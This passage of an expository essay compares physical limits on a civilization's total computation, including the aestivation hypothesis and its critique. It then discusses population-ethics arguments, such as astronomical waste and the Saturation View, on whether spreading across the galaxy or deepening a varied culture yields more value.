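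"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings of 18 months each, and $2^{400}$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$, roughly the total budget of operations. The figure is far too generous as a forecast because it in effect starts from a single bit. Starting from $10^{21}$ operations per second, the combined speed of the world's computers, the same doubling would use up the budget in about 450 years. Any individual computer would reach the limits on speed per kilogram much earlier.

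Gurses derives his ceiling on total computation from entropy instead of energy. Every irreversible operation adds at least $k \ln 2$ of entropy, and the region inside a horizon can hold only about $3 \times 10^{122}\,k$. A civilization confined to that region can therefore perform at most about $5 \times 10^{122}$ irreversible operations, whatever fuel it has. This ceiling doesn't apply to reversible operations, for which Gurses gives a maximum rate of $2.3 \times 10^{103}$ per second in the whole region.

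| | Limit | What it counts | Period and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | $10^{120}$ | Changes of state of every kind | The past, in all matter in the observable universe |
| Krauss and Starkman | $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ | Bits processed, each at the Landauer minimum | The future, in one central computer |
| Gurses | $5 \times 10^{122}$ | Irreversible operations | The future, anywhere inside one horizon |

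The three results are similar because each formula contains $c^5/\hbar G$ multiplied by the square of a time, and the times used happen to be about equal at present. Lloyd's formula uses the age of the universe, and the other two use $1/H$, the time set by the expansion rate. The similarity therefore doesn't mean that the universe has used up half its computing.

All the estimates about the future assume that the density of dark energy stays constant. If the acceleration strengthened instead, the horizon would grow warmer and it would be better to compute early. In one such case, Krauss and Starkman find that scattered computers would outperform a central one by a factor of up to ten billion. If dark energy faded, the temperature could keep falling and Dyson's scheme might work after all.

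### Waiting for a colder universe

The cosmic background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin and will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to the temperature of the cosmological horizon, which is about $10^{30}$ times lower. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a joule saved until then would power about $10^{30}$ times as many irreversible operations as it would today. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy then, would support more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

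Sandberg and colleagues suggest that old civilizations may already be waiting for the universe to cool. On their aestivation hypothesis (to aestivate is to sleep through a hot season), such civilizations expanded early, secured their matter and then became inactive, which would explain why nobody sees them. The explanation requires civilizations that matured before humanity, stayed coordinated for an immense time and could keep rivals out. A civilization that never left home could also wait, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that its existence wouldn't explain the absence of visible civilizations, since less patient ones would still be visible. It would also risk losing its resources to an expansionist civilization while it was inactive.

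Impatience need not be an obstacle, because software minds could pause until the wait was over. Members would have to agree to pause, though, because any who preferred to stay awake could use the shared supplies.

The full factor of $10^{30}$ is out of reach in practice. At a temperature of $10^{-30}$ kelvin, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about $10^{17}$ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. A more realistic plan is to compute at $10^{-8}$ kelvin, the point below which quantum effects rather than heat cause most memory errors. The sky will be that cold in about 270 billion years.

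| Ordinary matter of one supercluster, turned into energy | Working temperature | Bits erased | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used now | 2.7 K | $7 \times 10^{84}$ | 1 |
| Used within $10^{33}$ years | $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ K | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | 360,000 |
| Used over $6 \times 10^{44}$ years | $10^{-8}$ K | $2 \times 10^{93}$ | 270 million |
| Theoretical extreme | $10^{-30}$ K | $2 \times 10^{115}$ | about $10^{30}$ |

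Sandberg and colleagues list $10^{80}$ for the second row, but their stated power and temperature give about $10^{90}$. That row assumes a deadline set by proton decay, which some theories predict but nobody has observed. If protons decay in roughly that time, the $10^{-8}$ kelvin version would lose its matter long before it finished.

If the argument were right, it would strongly favour staying at home. A civilization that could travel at 99% of light speed could reach about 69,000 times as much matter as one supercluster contains, while waiting at home would multiply its computing by at least 360,000. A civilization that expanded first and then waited would do best, so Sandberg and colleagues expect civilizations to do both.

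### Where the entropy can go now

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization has no reason to sleep yet. They accept that each irreversible operation has to put its entropy somewhere, but say it needn't go into the sky, because the universe is full of things that can still absorb it.

Take two one-kilogram blocks of rock at 400 and 100 kelvin, each of which gains or loses 1,000 joules for every degree of temperature change. If they touch, both end up at 250 kelvin, their total entropy rises, and nobody has gained anything. An ideal engine between them can instead use the flow of heat to drive a machine that erases bits and puts the bits' entropy into the colder block. The blocks still end up at 250 kelvin with the same total energy. The number of bits erased is

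$$\frac{1000}{k \ln 2} \, \ln \frac{250^2}{400 \times 100} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{25}$$

The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this expression, so the result would be the same in a trillion years. The civilization uses up negentropy, the amount by which the entropy of its supplies can still increase, and erasing one bit of information takes one bit of negentropy at any date.

Sandberg and colleagues mention that stores of order could be used to erase information, but they treat energy as the practical measure. Bennett and colleagues show that Sandberg's conclusion follows only if a civilization's fuel can do much work yet absorb almost no entropy, which is not true of planets, stars and gas. A civilization that can compute reversibly and avoid waste can therefore start computing today without reducing how much it can compute later.

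Waiting does help after everything within reach has come to the same temperature. Suppose the exhausted matter is $r$ times as warm as the sky and has a heat capacity of $C$. With the sky as its cold sink, a civilization can then erase

$$N = \frac{C\,(r - 1 - \ln r)}{k \ln 2}$$

bits before its matter is as cold as the sky. If $r$ is 10, the bracket equals 6.7. If the civilization waits until $r$ is 1,000, the bracket equals 992, so waiting yields almost 150 times as many bits. One that started at once and then exploited each tiny drop in the sky's temperature as it happened would get practically nothing beyond the original 6.7. At this late stage, patience is worth as much as Sandberg and colleagues claim.

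Even then, Bennett and colleagues suggest, a civilization might postpone the sleep by building a large insulated box and trapping some of the sky's radiation inside. As the outside cools, the trapped radiation becomes another store with a known temperature, and the civilization can reversibly transfer entropy into it. It can repeat this as long as there is unclaimed matter to build boxes from, including rock that has no value as fuel.

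The falling temperature of the sky is thus a reason to expand, because a civilization gains by controlling even inert matter before it has any reason to wait. The same reasoning applies to projects other than computing. Arranging stars into a work of art, for example, also uses negentropy to overcome friction.

The critique relies on a simple model that treats the sky as an endless heat sink with a falling temperature. The model leaves out the thinning of the radiation, the leakage of heat through any insulation and the size of atoms. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether even the late reason for waiting would survive in a realistic cosmology. They also assume that a civilization can handle matter almost without waste. The original argument still has some force for a civilization that has to release its heat into the sky, as all present machines on Earth ultimately do.

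A more general case for saving resources remains. Stars radiate entropy into space whether or not anyone uses their light. Sandberg and colleagues see little reason to stop them, since a star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as radiation over its lifetime and a civilization could turn the rest into energy later. But the reasoning of Bennett and colleagues implies that uncontrolled burning still wastes order that the civilization could have used for something else. A civilization that cared about the distant future would therefore have reason to act now, and much of that activity would be visible.

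### Which limit comes first

A compact civilization would have trouble getting rid of heat long before it reached the limits on speed and memory. Gurses calculates that Lloyd's one-litre laptop would radiate $4.0 \times 10^{26}$ watts, about the output of the Sun, if it shed faulty bits as fast as its surface allowed. At that rate, it would use up the energy in its one kilogram of mass in less than a billionth of a second.

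If the civilization relies on irreversible operations, its efficiency gains end before its energy use approaches the output of its star, which happens after about 1,700 years at present growth. From then on, the supply of power limits how fast it can compute. Fuel limits how much it can compute in total, but only much later, because the Sun's mass, if turned entirely into energy, would sustain the Sun's present output for about 15 trillion years.

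The cosmic limits are irrelevant to such a civilization. Even if it saved all that energy and used only the minimum per operation at the horizon's temperature, it could perform about $10^{100}$ irreversible operations, a tiny fraction of Gurses's limit of $5 \times 10^{122}$. If most of its computing is reversible, how much it can compute depends more on its error rate and the matter available for building devices than on the star's output.

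The first new limit on an expanding civilization is the speed of its frontier, which makes growth of 1.7% a year impossible less than a thousand years after the civilization outgrows its first star. Much later, the expansion of space cuts off new supplies and divides the colonies into isolated groups. Each group then has its own horizon, which limits how many irreversible operations it can perform, but it will usually run out of energy before reaching that limit. The Local Group, with a mass of about four trillion Suns, has enough energy for roughly $3 \times 10^{112}$ operations at the lowest possible temperature, about one ten-billionth of the number its horizon allows. Only a civilization that had gathered matter from a vast number of other galaxies could come near the horizon's limit.

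Rapid growth therefore ends at nearly the same point in the histories of both kinds of civilization, but the expanding one ends up with far more matter. At 99% of light speed, it can reach about $10^{20}$ solar masses in stars alone.

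## Whether variety or quantity is worth more

A civilization that spreads can collect far more matter than one that stays at home. Whether it also gains far more value depends on how value adds up, which physical laws don't determine.

### The astronomical waste argument

In the best-known argument for quantity, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treats unused stars as a loss, because their energy could have supported happy people. The argument has four premises:

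1. A happy life is good, and more of them would be better.
2. Their value adds up, so the trillionth happy life is worth as much as the first.
3. A life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it.
4. Advanced technology could use the resources within reach to support an enormous number of happy people.

Bostrom cautiously estimates that the local supercluster could support ten billion biological people around each of its ten trillion stars, or $10^{23}$ people at any one time. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in colonizing it means about 30 trillion fewer lives.

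Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed, even though this seems to be an argument for rushing. His reason is that a delay loses only a tiny share of the total that extinction would lose entirely. Ord estimates that one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year. At that rate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as starting 50 million years earlier. Bostrom's own figure is more than ten million years. He concludes that utilitarians should above all maximize the probability that settlement eventually happens.

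Premise 1 is controversial because a person who never exists can't be deprived of anything. Someone who cares only about how well existing people fare won't think an empty galaxy is a waste. Advocates of richness usually attack premise 2 instead.

### The case for richness

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that God chose the world with the simplest laws and the richest phenomena. A crystal has simple laws but only one pattern, and a random heap has no simple law. In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz wrote that a library of a thousand finely bound copies of Virgil would be a poor one. A reader who doesn't share his theology still needs a reason to think that richness is good. His test also doesn't favour a small civilization, since the same laws can produce more phenomena with more matter.

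Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which rises with the diversity of its parts and with how tightly they form a whole. This supports the view, held by people who favour compactness, that distant settlements add little to a civilization's richness.

In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal bases an ethics on cosmic evolution and takes its endless continuation as the ultimate good. This assumes that evolution is worth continuing. A defender could say that every other good depends on it, but then evolution is valuable only as a means, and a period of evolution that produced none of those goods would have no value.

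### A galaxy of copies and a planet whose culture deepens

Imagine a galaxy with ten billion digital minds around each of its hundred billion stars. All $10^{21}$ of them live the same very happy life, with identical thoughts. Then imagine one planet with ten billion people who are just as happy but all different, and whose science, music and friendships keep getting deeper. If value adds up over lives, the galaxy is a hundred billion times better, which many people find very hard to believe.

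Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, explains why most theories of population ethics favour copies even when the number of lives is the same. The argument starts with a world of excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others.

1. Raise everyone to the level of the best-off person. Some people gain and nobody loses, so the world improves.
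2. Replace everyone with a copy of that best-off person. If only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, the world is exactly as good as before.

The world of copies is therefore better than the varied one. Anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of the two steps. The Saturation View rejects both unless the variety of lives stays the same.

It does this with a map on which similar kinds of experience lie close together. In a toy version, the map is a grid of nine squares. A happy experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and the neighbouring ones. A square that receives $x$ units of welfare is worth $x/(x+1)$, which never quite reaches 1. Suppose a world has 54 units of welfare.

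| How the welfare is distributed | Value |
|---|---|
| 54 units, all of the kind in the middle of the top row | 5.4 |
| 108 units, all of that kind | 5.7 |
| 27 units of that kind and 27 of the kind in the middle of the bottom row | 7.6 |

Doubling the number of copies adds much less value than making half of them different. A world with only one kind is always worth less than 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied world can be worth close to 9.

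The map is also the weak point, because someone has to decide which experiences lie close together. Forethought treats it as a mathematical device for producing plausible rankings, without claiming that it describes anything independent of them. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to fixing a map of valuable experiences in advance, and says Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking this style of thinking. A civilization that relied on such a map might never look for valuable experiences missing from it.

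The best argument for variety starts with a single life. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, a follow-up to the draft, MacAskill asks whether anyone would want a very long life that repeated its single best moment, even with no risk of boredom. He expects many people to choose a range of wonderful experiences instead. If variety makes a life better, it might also make a world better.

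One person can enjoy the variety within a life, but nobody lives all the lives in a galaxy. *The Reified Referent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's objection that "no one benefits from this variety". The essay describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a massage while the other eats a wonderful meal. In the second world, both eat the meal. If all the experiences are equally good, neither person would care which world they were in, so it is hard to see who the first world could be better for.

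MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that Thornley's principle would also rule out valuing art, knowledge or nature apart from their effect on anyone's welfare. The essay's author accepts that consequence but is puzzled by a different reply, that nobody experiences a sum of happiness either. A sum of happiness at least counts only things that somebody feels. So the sealed rooms are a harder case for variety than for quantity, though both sides judge the world from a viewpoint that nobody in it has.

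On the Saturation View, two identical blissful lives are worth nearly twice as much as one, and the value of each extra copy falls off only when there are a great many. MacAskill contrasts this with the theory that two identical experiences are really one. On that theory, an exact copy of a blissful life adds nothing, but a copy that differs only in the colour of one background object adds almost a whole life's worth of value. The best future would then consist of nearly identical lives with trivial differences.

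The result depends heavily on how many copies it takes for their total value to approach its ceiling. In one illustration in the draft, that value is still less than halfway to the ceiling after about $10^{36}$ copies. The imagined galaxy has only $10^{21}$, so each copy would count almost in full and the galaxy would still be worth more than the planet. For the planet to be worth more, all possible copies together would have to be worth less than its ten billion different lives. With the toy formula, the trillionth copy would then add less than a ten-thousandth as much value as the first, although its happiness would feel just as good.

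Hutter predicts that societies of software minds will value individual lives less once copying them takes almost no effort. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try a dangerous pastime, since the worst outcome would be losing a day. This prediction is about attitudes and doesn't show that a copied life is worth less.

Defenders of quantity can also point out that nobody has to fill a galaxy with copies. On almost any view, a hundred billion different cultures, all deepening, would be better than one. The thought experiment therefore counts against filling a galaxy with copies but gives little reason not to settle it.

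But variety might not arise on its own. If everyone separately chooses the best life they can find, they might all choose the same one. MacAskill suggests that variety could be a moral public good, something everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. An advocate of compactness could add that a single connected society could more easily agree on who explores what. But isolated settlements might diverge without any agreement.

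### An intricate world that nobody experiences

If complexity is a final good, then a planet covered in self-repairing crystal machinery as intricate as a rainforest is worth having, even if the machinery has no feelings and no mind will ever see it. The case has some practical importance because a civilization's machine successors could in principle be very intricate and feel nothing.

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, assuming nobody could ever see either, and judged the beautiful one better. By 1912 he had come to doubt that anything could be good without some consciousness. Leibniz avoided the problem because he thought every basic substance perceives, however dimly, so a world without any experience couldn't exist.

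*The Reified Referent* agrees with Moore's later view. It gives the example of a colourful forest, which would have no colour without a mind, because colour appears only when light meets a mind. People who imagine the unseen forest are in effect looking at it, which may be why it seems valuable. A commenter on the essay disagrees, and would prefer a universe with more truth and variety even if he never noticed the difference. Many people would also condemn a passing traveller who blew up the crystal planet for fun, but enjoying the destruction would seem ugly even if the planet were worth nothing.

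A more revealing test is whether someone would accept one person having a toothache for an hour if the planet could not exist otherwise. If they would refuse, they give unseen complexity almost no weight. If they would accept, and they think the values of complex things can be added together, they also have to accept that enough lifeless machinery would justify any amount of pain.

The best defence is to set a low limit on the value of unseen complexity. Complexity could then make one of two otherwise equally good worlds better, but it could never outweigh serious suffering. This view is coherent, but it gives complexity too little weight to be a civilization's main objective.

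### An intricate world of suffering

The intricate world could be full of minds that each suffer in their own complex way. Forethought calls this Diverse Hell and compares it with Uniform Hell, in which everyone is a copy of the worst-off person. MacAskill weakly inclines to think Diverse Hell is worse, but acknowledges that others don't share this intuition.

If complexity is good in itself, the diverse hell should be better in at least one respect than the uniform one, but few people would think it is. The same problem affects Vidal's ultimate good, because evolution could continue for ever in a world where every creature was in pain. He could require evolution to produce good lives, but then most of the value would come from those lives.

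One reply is that suffering outweighs the good of complexity, but this still implies that making a hell more intricate without adding suffering would improve it slightly. A better reply is that complexity is valuable only as part of something good, and can make a bad thing worse. A complicated plot can improve a novel, but a complicated scheme doesn't make a fraud any better. On this account, though, complexity has no fixed value of its own that a civilization could maximize.

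Even if quantity is worth more than variety, expansion may not be good, because it can multiply misery as easily as happiness. If one settlement in a thousand were a hell, and each hell were a thousand times as bad as an ordinary settlement was good, the hells would cancel out the good in all the others.

If the badness of suffering also levels off, then in a world that already has enough torture, one barely happy new life could make up for any amount of additional similar torture. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the Saturation View. If the badness of suffering instead adds up without limit while the value of happiness levels off, a tiny chance of an enormous hell can outweigh a near-certain paradise. Someone who held that view would have a strong reason to keep civilization small, or at least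 not to let it spread beyond anyone's control.

### Value that rises and value that levels off

Let $x$ be the amount of well-used resources, measured in star systems. Value might rise in proportion, so that $v = x$, or it might level off:

$$v = \frac{x}{x + h}$$

Here the greatest possible value is 1, and $h$ is the amount of resources needed to achieve half of it. Under one imaginary policy, a civilization stays at one star, uses it well, and has a 90% chance of lasting. Under another, it spreads to a billion stars, uses each only a tenth as well, and has a 60% chance of lasting because its colonies may fight. A civilization that fails is worth nothing.

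| How value rises | Expected value of staying | Expected value of spreading | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.9 | 60 million | Spread |
| Levels off, $h = 10$ | 0.08 | 0.60 | Spread |
| Levels off, $h = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Levels off, $h = 0.1$ | 0.82 | 0.60 | Stay |

The preferred policy changes at $h = 0.5$, where one star supplies two thirds of the value that unlimited resources would. So someone can believe that value levels off and still favour expansion. To favour staying at home on these numbers, they have to believe it levels off within a single planetary system.

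They also have to decide what the ceiling applies to. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, mention that our biosphere may be one of many, perhaps infinitely many. Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and a million stars elsewhere are already in good use. With $h = 0.1$, staying now adds about $9 \times 10^{-14}$ and spreading adds about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, more than 600,000 times as much. The curve is almost straight over the small stretch that one civilization can affect, at least until it becomes as large as everything else put together.

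In an essay in *Better Futures* written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that a ceiling on value favours staying at home only if it applies to the difference one civilization makes, whatever exists elsewhere. They object that such a ceiling can favour a policy that is less likely than its rival to bring the universe up to some levels of goodness, and no more likely to bring it up to any other. A low ceiling can also make the value of a large civilization fragile. If the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things level off separately, and one star system is enough to get more than halfway to either limit, then a single hellish system among $10^{22}$ happy ones would remove more than half of the future's value.

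The view that value rises in proportion to resources has an equally awkward consequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people in our solar system, with no war and almost no suffering. On this view, a guarantee of that utopia is worth far less than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. They note that someone could rank the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

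People who are unsure which rule is right can't avoid the problem by averaging over the rules. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a cautious policy offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of the best future. An ambitious policy offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Which policy is better depends on how much a unit of value under one rule is worth under the other, and MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no uncontroversial way to make that comparison.

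### What is done with the resources

If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that value may also depend on other factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, which multiply together, so that doing badly on any one of them would remove most of the value. A future of happy, free clones could fall far short because it had almost no diversity.

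In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. The best one in a thousand futures are worth 0.48 or more, so a typical future is worth less than a tenth of a really good one, even without any obvious disaster. The model assumes that the factors are independent and that none can make up for another. Neither assumption is certain. For example, free societies might also tend to be happy and diverse, in which case the factors would not be independent.

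How much a civilization loses through waste depends on how value grows with resources. If value levels off, a society that uses its stars badly can compensate by using more of them. If value is proportional to resources, using more stars doesn't make up for wasting one, so a civilization has to find the best use and apply it nearly everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best uses are probably far better than almost all others.

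This extends Bostrom's conclusion about safety. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving future would on average be worth 10% of the best one. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%. Despite this 36-fold difference, MacAskill considers work on improving surviving futures comparable in priority to work on survival, because progress on it is probably harder. The percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why an advocate of quantity also has reason to care how a civilization will use the stars before it hurries to reach them.

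### Complexity as a condition for other goods

A mixed view is that complexity matters only because other goods depend on it. A mind must be complex to understand a proof, love a friend or choose between careers. On this view, a civilization should want as much complexity as those goods require, and has no reason to want more.

Two of the thought experiments are easy to judge on this view. The crystal planet is worth nothing by itself, because it contains no knowledge, experience or freedom, though it would be worth something to a visitor who studied it. The intricate hell is bad, and its complexity may make it worse, since simple creatures can't feel dread or humiliation.

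The galaxy of copies is a harder case. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that people dislike it because it would be dull to live in. Its inhabitants would never meet anyone different from themselves, unless they were deceived about their whole lives. If so, a varied world is better for the people in it, even if variety has no value in itself. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up adds that good relationships may require people who differ. In that case, making the best world by copying would require copying at least a whole community, not just one happy person. Repeating an improved Earth seems much less objectionable to this reader than repeating one mind.

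Someone who values variety in itself will reply that a billion identical Earths waste a billion planets. The mixed view gives no single answer because the goods it includes add up differently. If people on a billion identical Earths all prove the same theorem, they have one theorem between them, but if each Earth has a happy child, there are a billion happy children. A person who cares mostly about knowledge will prefer the planet whose culture keeps deepening, and will want more planets only if they help that culture discover something new. A person who cares mostly about happy experience has reason to prefer the galaxy, if its inhabitants are as happy as described.
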